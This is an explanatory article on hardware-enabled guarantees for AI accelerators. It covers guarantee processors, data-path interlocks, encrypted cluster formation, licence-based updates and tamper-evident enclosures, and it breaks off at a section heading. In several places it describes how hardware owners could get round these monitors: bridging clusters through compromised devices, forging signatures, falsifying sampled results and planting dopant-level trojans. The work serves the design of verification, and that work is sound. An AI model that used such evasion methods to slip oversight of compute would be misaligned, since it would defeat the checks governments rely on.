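# Tamper-evident enclosures and board-level guarantee processors for AI hardware of different kinds

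## AI accelerators, boards and racks, and why someone would seal them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, or the circuit board that carries the chip. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has Trainium. Developers of the leading models need tens of thousands of these chips at a time and only a handful of firms can make them, so people who want to check what AI developers are doing often focus on the hardware. One group of proposals would put a small, openly auditable processor beside the accelerator to monitor or control its use, and would seal both in an enclosure that reveals or resists tampering. The best-known version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), whose small processor is called the guarantee processor.

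### From the die to the pod

The compute die, usually a piece of silicon a few centimetres across, does the arithmetic. Manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it in the same package. HBM holds the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the intermediate results the die needs next. It has to be close because a modern die processes data far faster than memory elsewhere on the board could supply it.

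The package sits on a board with its power circuitry and connectors. Boards go into a tray, a flat drawer that also holds ordinary processors (CPUs) to schedule the work and network interface controllers (NICs) to link the tray to the data-centre network. A rack is a column of trays. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, announced in January 2026, has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Several racks make a pod. A pod of Google's TPUs contains thousands of chips, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026).

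Accelerators exchange data over two networks. Scale-up links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, connect the chips in one rack or pod and are fast enough for the chips to share a single calculation, passing partial results between them partway through. The slower scale-out network starts at the NIC and connects these groups to each other. A large training run uses both networks at once. Anyone monitoring an accelerator therefore has to consider both, because a monitor at the NIC alone would miss everything the GPUs in a 72-GPU rack send each other over the scale-up links.

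### What a guarantee would prove

Suppose two rival governments agree that neither will train a model beyond some amount of computation, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A US executive order has already used a threshold of this kind, requiring developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). Published training logs would be weak evidence of compliance, because whoever owns the machines can edit them, and honest logs would give the rival a good deal of know-how. There may also be no third party that both governments would let in to inspect.

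A hardware-backed guarantee is meant to provide evidence from the machine itself without revealing secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a compute limit. Each guarantee processor counts the operations behind each intermediate result and sends a signed receipt with it, and the next processor adds its own count. If devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z FLOP, the receipt for the combined result records X + Y + Z. The chain of receipts goes back to the random numbers from which training began. The last step removes this detail, so the other side receives only a statement that the model took less than L FLOP, where L is the agreed limit.

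The second example concerns what did *not* run. A developer may want to prove that its data centre has run only the models it declared. Petrie and colleagues would do this by "compute accounting": verify every declared workload, add them up, and compare the total with what the hardware could have done. If *C* is the capacity of the cluster over some period and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the verified workloads, then

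hidden computation ≤ *C* − (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ).

Take an invented cluster of 10,000 accelerators, each doing 10^15 operations a second. Flat out, it would reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days. If verified receipts cover 95% of its capacity, a secret run in the remaining 5% would need more than six years to get to the same place. (Real clusters run well below their peak rate, so the prover would have to account for idle time as well.)

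Both schemes have limits. Petrie and colleagues consider it an open problem that a developer could do computation on other machines beforehand and bring in the results disguised as training data. Counting operations also doesn't reveal their purpose, since a model that finds software flaws does the same arithmetic whether its owner wants to fix them or exploit them.

One reason to use hardware is that cryptographic alternatives are still "egregiously expensive" for AI workloads, according to IFP's *Faster AI diffusion through hardware-based verification*, a policy paper that favours the enclosure and guarantee processor. These alternatives, such as zero-knowledge proofs, can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its contents.

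In this literature, the prover owns the hardware and makes claims about its use, and the verifier checks those claims. How much protection the verifier needs depends on how the prover might cheat. A covert adversary agrees to monitoring, then exploits any gap that carries little risk of discovery. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, points out in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* that a single detection defeats such a prover, which reverses security engineers' usual complaint that an attacker only has to succeed once. An overt adversary is willing to break the rules openly and accept the consequences, as a state might if it left a treaty and kept its data centres.

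In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue that a tamper-evident enclosure, which leaves traces for an inspector to find, is enough to check claims about past use when the adversary is covert. Promises about future use must also hold against an overt adversary, so they call for a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the accelerator before the owner can bypass the guarantee.

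### Security on the die, and who has it

Chip companies already sell something close to this under the name confidential computing. One part of it is attestation, in which a device signs a statement about what it is and what it runs. The signing key is put into the chip during manufacture, and the statement is very hard to forge without it. Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the processor's hardware isolates from the operating system and the data centre's operators. According to Jang's early 2026 explainer, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a TEE must prevent outsiders from viewing data in use and from altering the data or the running code.

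CPUs have offered confidential computing for years, but the first GPU to support it was Nvidia's H100, in July 2023. Jang heard at an industry workshop that Nvidia had started the research because one customer asked for it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of how much the protection slows inference, reports that the H100 encrypts data moving between CPU and GPU but leaves both HBM and NVLink unprotected. Nvidia's next generation, the B100, adds encryption for both, according to the study, which could not measure the resulting slowdown because no cloud company yet offered the B100 in that mode. The Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection in the rack, and VentureBeat calls it the first platform to offer confidential computing at that scale.

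Other companies' chips are a different matter. From public documentation, Jang concluded that only Nvidia offered confidential computing on the accelerator itself:

| Accelerator | Protection that Jang found in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and later | TEE and attestation on the GPU |
| AMD Instinct | An encrypted, authenticated channel to a TEE on the CPU; no secure area on the GPU |
| Google TPUv7 | Secure boot and a root of trust on the chip; no memory encryption in hardware |
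| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Strong isolation in the surrounding cloud platform; no equivalent memory encryption on the chip |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two ways to protect an accelerator: build the protection in or, as a fallback, extend it from the CPU. AMD's arrangement uses the fallback, which Jang reports the paper itself acknowledges is not completely secure. The difference in protection matters because the big developers use a mix of hardware. Anthropic trains and runs models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and OpenAI has signed deals with AMD and Broadcom to supplement its Nvidia fleet. An agreement that relied on Nvidia's attestation would leave out a good part of the world's AI computing.

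*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) roughly asks every manufacturer to catch up. It sets requirements for guarding models against the most capable states. Accelerators must protect a model even when an attacker controls the host machine or has physical access to the hardware, and racks must have shielded enclosures. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of independent "security blocks" across each new chip, so that an attacker has no single point to defeat. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, about half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

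The obstacle, then, is time rather than space on the die. Changes of this kind have to be made to each chip design separately, with the manufacturer's help, and do nothing for chips already in service. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding them to all the leading designs would take one to four years. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to replace the old ones in frontier work, a figure they take from the research institute Epoch AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Their target was to have flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. On these numbers, work started in April 2025, the date of their report, would finish between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

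Confidential computing protects a customer from the company that runs the data centre, but the customer must still trust the chip designer. A verifier from a rival government has little reason to trust Nvidia or Huawei.

### How the idea moved to the board

The flexHEG concept came from David "davidad" Dalrymple, then at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo, introduced it publicly in August 2024. The memo required that nobody, however skilled at physical tampering, be able to bypass the check without permanently breaking the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

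The memo proposed four layers to meet them: a secure processor (later the guarantee processor), connections that feed it information about the workload, a tamper detector that can disable the chip, and a power source that works offline. One option for disabling the chip was nanothermite, a fine powder that burns extremely hot, with a circuit that would prevent ignition only while the circuit had power.

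The fuller interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), followed on 23 August. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues preferred a separate chip on the board because outsiders would find it easier to audit than a block inside a closed-source accelerator, it would disrupt the accelerator designers' work less, and engineers could reuse it across accelerators. They note, however, that a smuggler who intercepts accelerators before anyone adds the guarantee processor has unrestricted chips, unless the manufacturer has cryptographically paired the two.

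In his February 2025 talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) said that the guarantee processor need not sit on its own die. The original design put it there because the team expected to demonstrate the idea with an existing Nvidia chip. For future chips, he would put it on the accelerator's die, as a separate domain. So part of the case for putting it on the board was convenience. The arguments from audit and reuse do not depend on that, and they are the ones that matter for a design meant to cover many kinds of accelerator.

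ARIA then commissioned a three-part report, dated April 2025. Part I is an overview by Petrie and three co-authors, including Nora Ammann and Dalrymple; Part II is an engineering study by Petrie and Aarne; and Part III covers international agreements. Part I is a little less ambitious than Dalrymple's original proposal, in which a device with flawless software would enforce an agreed set of rules entirely by itself, without any authority needing to know who owned it or where it was. Part I calls key parts of that proposal probably infeasible, at least for early versions. It predicts that inspectors will have to visit some devices, so someone will have to keep a register of them. It also treats verification alone, with no power to block anything, as a serious alternative to enforcement.

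The last two of Petrie and Aarne's 25 design goals are compatibility with the different accelerators that frontier developers use and integration at short notice, in case countries have no chance to cooperate years before a treaty. They are thinking particularly of countries that are not allowed to buy Nvidia's newest chips, and whose own accelerators would need the equipment quickly. They therefore discuss retrofits at length. A guarantee processor might replace the NIC or plug into a spare slot (the trays of an NVL72 rack have eight for storage drives, and operators may not fill them all). Firmware and software changes would be quicker still, but they would rely on the chip's existing security, which is weak in many accelerators. Their report sets compatibility as a goal but does not demonstrate it. O'Gara and colleagues, writing up an August 2024 workshop, likewise hold that mechanisms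 must adapt to the variety of chips and networks.

### Money and prototypes

The 2024 memo predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025, and a small one was already under way. In their interim report, Petrie and colleagues mention a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They say it was never meant to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also refer to a prototype that measured power use from outside the accelerator, which is about the least intrusive monitoring possible.

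Larger sums came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for a few wealthy donors. Its *Application Announcement* (2024) asked for documented prototypes within twelve months. Applicants had to take components from an early technology readiness level, typically 2 to 4 on the standard nine-point scale, to 6 or 7, where a prototype works in realistic conditions. They also had to publish their designs openly, except for tamper-evident parts that publicity might weaken. The fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in grants, a very small budget by the standards of chip development. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $2.7 million of it. About three-quarters of the total went to three companies: Earendil received $1.34 million for two projects, Amodo Design $1.23 million and TamperSec $461,000. Most of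 the rest went to university groups.

Of the grantees, TamperSec works most directly on enclosures. In a job advertisement, Jonathan H describes its product as a physical enclosure for AI hardware that stops even nanometre-scale modifications to the chip. This is the company's own description, and it was still hiring engineers to design the product. In April 2026 Cankaya and colleagues still listed tamper-proof enclosures among proposed solutions. Funders still prefer designs that can be added to existing machines. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* seeks designs usable within one to five years and ranks firmware updates and retrofits ahead of new chips. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft for rival states, also starts from retrofitting.

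Some of this newer work drops the guarantee processor. Cankaya and colleagues think it is difficult to get two hostile parties to trust the same chip, and cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip manufacture, which found no technique sufficient on its own against a highly capable adversary. They say transparent designs and supply chains could also establish that trust, but their own scheme does not rely on it. They would tap the cables where data enter and leave the data centre, and record a cryptographic fingerprint (a hash) of everything that passes. The verifier can later pick a fingerprint and demand that the prover reproduce the data behind it in a secure facility. They expect that a small engineering team could build a demonstration device in a few months. It would work with any accelerator, because it does not connect to the accelerators directly. But the scheme assumes that inspectors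 watch the whole site closely enough to be sure that no data leave by another route, so it has to secure the whole building, where flexHEG secures each board.

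## The guarantee processor and the interlock on the data path

A guarantee processor collects measurements from an accelerator, checks them against agreed rules and signs a certificate stating the result. The checking happens on the device, and the owner decides who sees the certificate. In designs that also enforce the rules, the guarantee processor can stop the accelerator from running.

### How it differs from existing security chips

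Servers already contain several small processors with security duties. The simplest is the trusted platform module (TPM), which stores a secret key out of reach of the main processor and uses it to sign, encrypt and check signatures. O'Gara and colleagues point out that such parts cannot test their input, so anyone who feeds one a false measurement gets back a valid signature on it. A guarantee processor needs everything a TPM has, plus its own access to the workload and the ability to run new checking programs. Petrie and Aarne think some existing TPM designs could serve as a minimal guarantee processor.

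A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer through which data-centre staff monitor a server over a separate network. It has access to useful data about the board, such as power use. But the operator controls it, and the operator is the party the verifier wants to check.

The guarantee processor could also be one of the security cores on the accelerator itself. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU, and some of them make up a system processor with access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. Technically this is an excellent place for a guarantee processor, but the designs are generally proprietary, which makes them hard to audit. Intel's Management Engine, a separate processor inside many Intel CPUs that handles anti-theft functions and unlocks paid features, is also hard to audit because Intel keeps its code closed and obfuscated.

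Petrie and Aarne want a processor simple enough that its design can be published in full without revealing trade secrets. They would build on open-source security chips such as OpenTitan, and they estimate that it would take 10 to 40 person-years to produce a design that other manufacturers could drop into their own hardware.

### What the processor needs

The first requirement is secure boot, which means the chip starts only software with a valid signature. It goes with rollback protection, in which the chip keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects any older release, so the owner can't reinstall one with a known flaw. A standard attack on secure boot is voltage glitching, in which the attacker disturbs the power supply at the exact moment the chip checks the signature, making the check wrongly succeed. A common defence is to repeat the check several times and look for inconsistencies.

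The processor also needs a clock, because some rules depend on time. Without one, O'Gara and colleagues note, an owner could stockpile temporary permits and use them all at once. A related part is the monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. It is hard to build because flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, is too slow to record every operation and wears out with frequent writing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count to flash about once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough energy to save the final value if the power fails. To count rare events, the chip could burn one tiny fuse per event.

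The processor uses random numbers to make encryption keys and to choose which of the accelerator's results to recheck. If the owner could predict that choice, they could falsify only the results the processor would skip. The device's private key should be generated inside the chip, because if it is generated elsewhere and copied in, a copy may survive outside. The cryptographic circuits must not leak secrets through their timing or power use.

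Speed is the most demanding item on the list. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to keep up with one streaming multiprocessor, the repeated computing unit of an Nvidia GPU. A chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation has 192 of these, so the guarantee processor could recompute about half a percent of the accelerator's work. Random sampling makes this more useful than it might seem. If the processor rechecks 1 result in 192 and the owner falsifies *k* of them, then

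chance of catching at least one = 1 − (191/192)^*k*.

For 600 false results, the chance is about 96%. (This assumes that an honest result always passes. Different chips can round the same sum slightly differently, so the check needs either some tolerance or a fixed order of operations.)

### What it can measure, and from where

The accelerator's memory (HBM) is the richest source, and a snapshot of it would support claims about a model's architecture. The guarantee processor could read it through direct memory access (DMA), a standard way for one device to read another's memory. Nvidia supports DMA by other companies' devices, but at the time of Petrie and Aarne's report, its confidential computing mode blocked it, so an owner could not use that mode and this kind of monitor together.

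A log of instructions takes up much less space. The instructions arrive as kernels, small programs that the CPU sends to the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne guess that each accelerator receives ten kernels a second and that each kernel takes a kilobyte to describe, which comes to 10 kilobytes a second. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would together produce a gigabyte every second, too much for each device to keep a full copy. The log also shows only what the accelerator received, so someone still has to trust that the accelerator carried out those instructions.

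Most AI chips have performance counters, which tally arithmetic operations and memory transfers to help programmers find bottlenecks. Users can reset them, so O'Gara and colleagues call for secure meters that users can't alter. Power readings reveal less about the computation, but they are hard to fake without physical changes to the hardware. Network traffic shows how accelerators work together, which monitoring a single chip can't reveal, because each chip seems to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. If a guarantee processor combined several of these sources, a cheat would have to falsify all of them consistently.

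Which sources are available, and how far to believe them, depends on where the guarantee processor sits.

| Position | What it can observe | How easily an owner could falsify the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Card in a spare PCIe slot (the standard socket for add-in boards) | Accelerator memory, through DMA | Possible for a skilled attacker, because the data cross several components on the way |
| Management module | Power use and other board data; perhaps memory, through PCIe | Easier than on the main data path |
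| NIC | All traffic to the scale-out network; memory, through DMA | Hard for the traffic; memory readings have the same weakness as the PCIe card's |
| Chiplet or block in the accelerator's package | Potentially memory, instructions and the state of the chip | Hardest, because the signals stay inside the package |

The positions where a guarantee processor can observe the most are also the hardest to install one in. An operator can swap a plug-in management module with little disruption, because the accelerator's performance barely depends on it. Adding a chiplet (a small separate die inside the package) requires the accelerator designer's cooperation and years of notice. The NIC is in between. Amazon already fits its own network cards in place of Nvidia's in NVL72 racks, so another company's part can work there. But the big cloud companies have built their own network management and encryption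 around these cards, and Petrie and Aarne expect that replacing those with a flexHEG version would be costly. They still pick the NIC as the most promising component for an outside team to modify.

Memory chips might become a fifth option. The main manufacturers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are trying to add processors to their products. All the leading accelerators use HBM, so a guarantee processor built into it would transfer between them more easily than most other guarantee processors.

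### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock on the accelerator's main data path. Whatever enters or leaves the accelerator has to pass through the interlock, and the guarantee processor reads the data there. If the monitor were outside this path, the owner might be able to feed it one set of data while the accelerator worked on another.

Suppose that two blocks of numbers go in through the interlock and a third comes out, and the developer's software declares that the third is the product of the first two. The guarantee processor has the inputs and the output, so it can recompute a few randomly chosen entries and compare them with the output. This check works however the accelerator got the answer, and whether or not its maker has published the design. The verifier can therefore treat the accelerator as a black box, which Petrie and Aarne expect would speed up adaptation to unfamiliar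 chips and require less information from their designers.

The argument depends on the interlock covering every data path into and out of the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne's diagram shows one accelerator with a single path, but an H100 has NVLink connections to other GPUs and a PCIe connection to the rest of the server. An interlock in the NIC would miss the NVLink traffic and whatever the CPU sends directly to the accelerator. The black box behind a NIC is therefore a whole tray or rack, with all its CPUs and GPUs, and the guarantee processor can only check what enters and leaves that box. To see further inside, the processor would have to use DMA, which risks false readings.

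Hidden state is another difficulty. If the accelerator stores data that affects the result but that the guarantee processor can't read, recomputing from the visible inputs may give a different answer even when the owner is honest.

Moving the interlock closer to the compute die would let it monitor more of the traffic, but it would have to handle much higher data rates. An H100 exchanges about 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, 900 over NVLink and 3,000 with its HBM. An interlock also has to keep pace with each new generation of accelerators, whereas a power sensor can stay unchanged for years. Petrie and Aarne suggest a lighter version that reads a buffer on the data path and leaves other circuits to move and encrypt the data.

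The guarantee processor still needs a way to determine from raw data whether the rules were followed. The simplest is to keep logs for human auditors, who would then see the developer's secrets. Another is to classify workloads automatically from signs such as power use and communication patterns, but an owner willing to break the rules openly could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed. Petrie and Aarne prefer to have the developer's software declare each operation as it happens. The guarantee processor checks a sample of the declarations and builds a record, called a compute graph, of how each block of data was produced. It can then, for instance, count the operations that went into a model across many accelerators. They estimate that designing a language for these declarations and a system to check them would take about 20 person-years, and acknowledge that the approach needs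 significant research before anyone can deploy it.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

In a large workload, the guarantee processors have to exchange data over cables that the owner can reach. They use two kinds of encryption. In public-key cryptography each device has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message to it, and a private key, which alone can decrypt the message. This is slow. Symmetric encryption is much faster but needs the same secret key at both ends. Petrie and Aarne's protocol uses the slow kind to deliver keys for the fast kind:

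1. The operator declares a map of the cluster, which gives every device a unique ID and lists the pairs that may communicate.
2. Each guarantee processor works out from the map which devices it has to send data to.
3. It obtains their public keys. In one version it asks an outside authority, which can set limits on time or bandwidth and sends back the keys with a certificate of approval. In the other it looks them up in a local table.
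4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption engine on its outgoing path.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each recipient's public key and sends the copies out.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key. They can also check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the key into the engines on their incoming paths, and data can start to flow.

A device without the session key receives only noise, so the guarantee processors have a reliable list of which accelerators are working together and can limit how many do so. O'Gara and colleagues describe a cap that only a regulator could raise, and some ways around it. An owner might pass data through the CPU instead of the direct links, which would be somewhat slower, or break into a few devices and use them as a bridge between two supposedly separate clusters. The bridge would carry only the averaged updates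 to the model, so a handful of compromised devices could connect thousands of intact ones.

The protocol gives each sender a single key for all its recipients, because AI workloads often send the same data to many devices at once. As a result, an attacker who opens one recipient can read or forge everything from the devices that send to it. To limit forgery, each sender could occasionally use its private key to sign a summary of what it has sent. Some network switches also need guarantee processors, because they do calculations on the data they carry and must decrypt it first. Switches that use Nvidia's SHARP technology, for example, add up numbers passing through the network.

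The choice in step 3 between an outside authority and local tables is partly political. An outside authority would see every cluster before it starts work, which could reassure treaty partners. Routing requests through it would also reduce slow public-key encryption. Without it, if every device in a cluster of 100,000 had to reach every other, each would have to encrypt its session key almost 100,000 times. But the owner would depend on the authority to start any job. Local tables would remove that dependence, provided someone trustworthy compiles them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare them.

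### The cost of encryption

The protocol uses AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts data and attaches a tag that reveals any alteration. It suits fast links because the engine can prepare most of the encryption before the data arrive, which keeps the delay close to zero. Each message needs a new number, called a nonce, because a single repeat may let an attacker work out the secret key.

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100. AES with a 256-bit key puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. The tag takes about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 simple 8-bit operations a second, so

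share of the chip's capacity = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15).

For NVLink, 900 × 10^9 × 75 comes to 6.75 × 10^13 operations a second, or 3.4% of capacity. The same sum for the other connections gives:

| Traffic | Gigabytes per second | Share of an H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3,000 | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 | 3.4% |
| PCIe | 128 | 0.5% |
| One 800-gigabit network card | 100 | 0.4% |

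The PCIe line in Petrie and Aarne's report repeats the HBM speed by mistake, but its result is right for 128 gigabytes a second. The last row applies their method to Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card. They would like a guarantee processor's encryption hardware to reach 1,600 gigabits a second eventually, which would double the share to 0.8%. Each additional terabyte a second takes about 3.8% of an H100. If a new accelerator has twice the link speed and twice the arithmetic speed, the share stays the same.

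These figures are rough. Most of an H100's capacity is in matrix-multiplication circuits, which are poorly suited to AES, so the percentages are a better guide to the size and power of a separate encryption engine than to lost working time. They suggest that encrypting network traffic would take little extra circuitry and power, and that encrypting NVLink would take more but still be practical. Encrypting HBM would take much more, which is another reason to keep the memory and the compute die inside the same protective barrier.

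If an interlock can't keep up with the data, Petrie and Aarne describe a fallback that takes less computation but doesn't keep the data secret. The sender attaches a tag to every block of data, but only a secret, random selection of the tags are real, and the receiver checks some of those. If the receiver checks one block in 100, an attacker who alters 300 blocks has about a 5% chance of going undetected. An attacker who needs to alter only one block will probably succeed, so the most important messages, such as operation counts, would always carry a real tag.

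### Changing the rules

Consumer devices accept any software update that the manufacturer has signed. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne replace the manufacturer with a group of *n* parties, at least *k* of whom must sign each update. The guarantee processor computes a hash of the new software, checks each signature against its list of authorised signers, ignores duplicates and accepts the update once it has *k* valid signatures. If five of seven parties must sign, four cannot force an update through on their own, and any three can block one.

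The threshold can vary with the type of update. Replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while adjusting a number within a preset range might require only a simple majority. An update can also change the list of signers or the threshold itself. Dalrymple thinks this could let an arrangement that starts with one or a few countries become more international without new hardware.

If the guarantee processor only has to verify, updates can be voluntary, because each certificate identifies the set of rules it refers to. Enforcement can't rely on voluntary updates, because an owner who disliked a new rule could decline to install it. The proposed remedy is to issue expiring licences that each specify a minimum software version. An accelerator stops or slows down if it runs out of licences or its software is too old. Intel already sells something similar, Intel On Demand, which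 unlocks chip features for customers who pay.

O'Gara and colleagues consider the obvious ways to cheat such a system. Owners might forge licences, so the provider signs them. They might reuse a licence, so each one has a serial number and the chip rejects any that is not newer than the last. They might share a licence among many chips, so each licence names a particular device. Tampering with the meter or the circuit that throttles the chip is harder to prevent, and the enclosure is meant to guard against it.

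The length of the licence determines how quickly a new rule takes effect. With three-month licences, an owner can ignore a rule for up to three months. Dalrymple wants updates to be possible about every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. Data centres that stay off the internet for security could still receive updates that often through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, without letting any data out.

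Owners may also want a promise that some rules will never change. Dalrymple would allow updates that permanently narrow what later updates can do. Petrie and Aarne discuss a fallback set of rules that nobody can revoke, under which the accelerator would always run at some reduced speed. They consider it a major drawback that nobody could repair a security flaw in the fallback without the owner's cooperation.

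### Signatures that may not last

Updates, licences, certificates and the safe delivery of session keys all depend on public-key signatures. The most widely used systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, would fall to a sufficiently large quantum computer. Events in December 2026 showed that the danger was closer than that. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency, NIST. The companies did not name the affected systems, but *NSA Post-Quantum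 Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk.

For a flexHEG, forged signatures would be worse than a broken enclosure. An owner who could forge them could make the guarantee processors on every device at once accept the owner's own software as a properly approved update, without opening any enclosure. A high signature threshold would not help if all the signers used the same broken signature scheme, because the owner could forge all the required signatures.

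Dalrymple asked in February 2025 for post-quantum hardware in every device, because owners might need it within the device's lifetime. Petrie and Aarne called quantum-safe signatures ideal but did not quite require them, though after December 2026 these signatures look necessary.

Choosing one post-quantum system and sealing it in is not enough either. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme then under consideration as a NIST standard. One of its researchers had developed the attack with an AI model, and it cut the effective key size by half. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explains that no system in use was affected. The same announcement included an improved attack on 128-bit AES weakened from 10 rounds to 7, which needs 2^105 specially chosen messages. It poses no practical danger to the 14-round version on the cluster's links.

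In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) concludes from the NSA's warning that organisations need to be able to change algorithms quickly. That is difficult with a tamper-proof device. O'Gara and colleagues would keep the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can modify. This prevents an owner from substituting another key, but it also prevents anyone from retiring a broken one. A designer could reduce the risk by requiring two signatures from unrelated cryptographic systems, so that one mathematical discovery would not be enough to forge a licence.

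### The fear of a backdoor

An owner has good reason to be wary of a chip that reads all of an accelerator's data and can shut the accelerator down. In the 1990s the NSA developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let government agencies listen in once they had established their authority to do so. It was never widely used because people objected to the surveillance and to weaknesses in the technology. An interlock could be more intrusive, since model weights and training data may pass through it before encryption. Petrie and Aarne note that a hostile state might also plant a trigger in it that disables a rival's accelerators on a signal, or one that introduces small errors to slow the rival's research, much as the Stuxnet malware did to Iran's nuclear programme.

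Dalrymple's reply is to limit what the governing authority can do. It may stop some computations from running, but only under policies that the owner can see. It must never be able to read or alter the owner's data, whatever later updates contain. The device must also work behind a data diode, which lets data in but not out. This last condition is the most convincing because owners can enforce it themselves, which would keep a chip that spies on them from sending anything out. A data diode does not prevent sabotage, however, because the trigger could arrive in an update or be a simple timer.

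To guard against hidden functions in general, Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest building part of the processor from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips with a uniform grid of circuits that the user configures after manufacture. The regular structure makes physical irregularities easier to spot, and the user can vary the configuration so that a saboteur at the factory can't predict what each circuit will do.

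These measures address secret off switches. An expiring licence is an off switch that everyone knows about, and publishing the design does not remove it. The voting rule can make the problem worse. In the example of seven parties and a threshold of five, three parties can block an unwelcome update. If the same rule applied to licences, those three could also shut down everyone's accelerators by refusing to sign new licences. Licences would therefore need a lower threshold than updates, or an irrevocable fallback with the drawback already described. Owners who find neither acceptable could still agree to verification alone.

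### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

Cankaya and colleagues dropped the guarantee processor over a more fundamental doubt about whether rival states can trust the same chip. Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, argues in the working draft that no known method can rule out tampering in any complex chip. Researchers have built hardware trojans by changing only the dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. Such a chip has no extra circuits and the same layout as an untampered one, and the two are hard to tell apart even with an electron microscope. This weakens the plan to compare published designs with scans. Cankaya also points to nuclear arms control, where specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

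Petrie and Aarne concede part of this, writing that a state that helps to design or manufacture the hardware could introduce subtle weaknesses, which may be very hard to guard against with confidence. The best protection they propose is to put processors from three manufacturers on the board, run the same instructions on all of them and use the majority result.

Cankaya's solution takes the same principle further. Each side uses a device that it trusts and the other does not. Both devices receive identical data through optical splitters, which are little more than fused glass fibres and have no circuitry in which to hide anything. No result leaves until the devices agree, and the owner receives a copy of everything the verifier's device sends out. A malicious device could still leak one bit each time it deliberately disagreed, so the two sides would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.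 Cankaya would apply this to network taps and to a small checking facility, perhaps as small as three server racks. These are far easier to guard than three processors on every board in a data centre, each with access to the owner's secrets.

The disagreement is mostly about where to put the duplicate hardware and how much of it to use. Cankaya seems to have the stronger argument on complexity, because a processor that can match a Blackwell streaming multiprocessor is far more complex than anything nuclear inspectors have agreed on.

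One of Cankaya's techniques might help flexHEG. A small trusted device keeps the owner's claimed answer and passes only the inputs to a fast, untrusted chip, which redoes the computation. Since the fast chip never receives the claimed answer, it can't fake a match. If a guarantee processor were split this way, only the smaller part would need to be trusted. That part would still hold the signing keys and approve updates, so the two governments would have to either both trust one very simple chip or install one each and require both chips to agree.

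## Kinds of secure enclosure and how they detect tampering

A guarantee processor's signature can be trusted only to the extent that its key is secret. An owner who opens the case can try to read the key with a probe, cut the wires used to stop the accelerator, or feed the interlock false data. Enclosures differ mainly in what happens after someone breaks in, which determines which guarantees they can support.

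### Three kinds of enclosure

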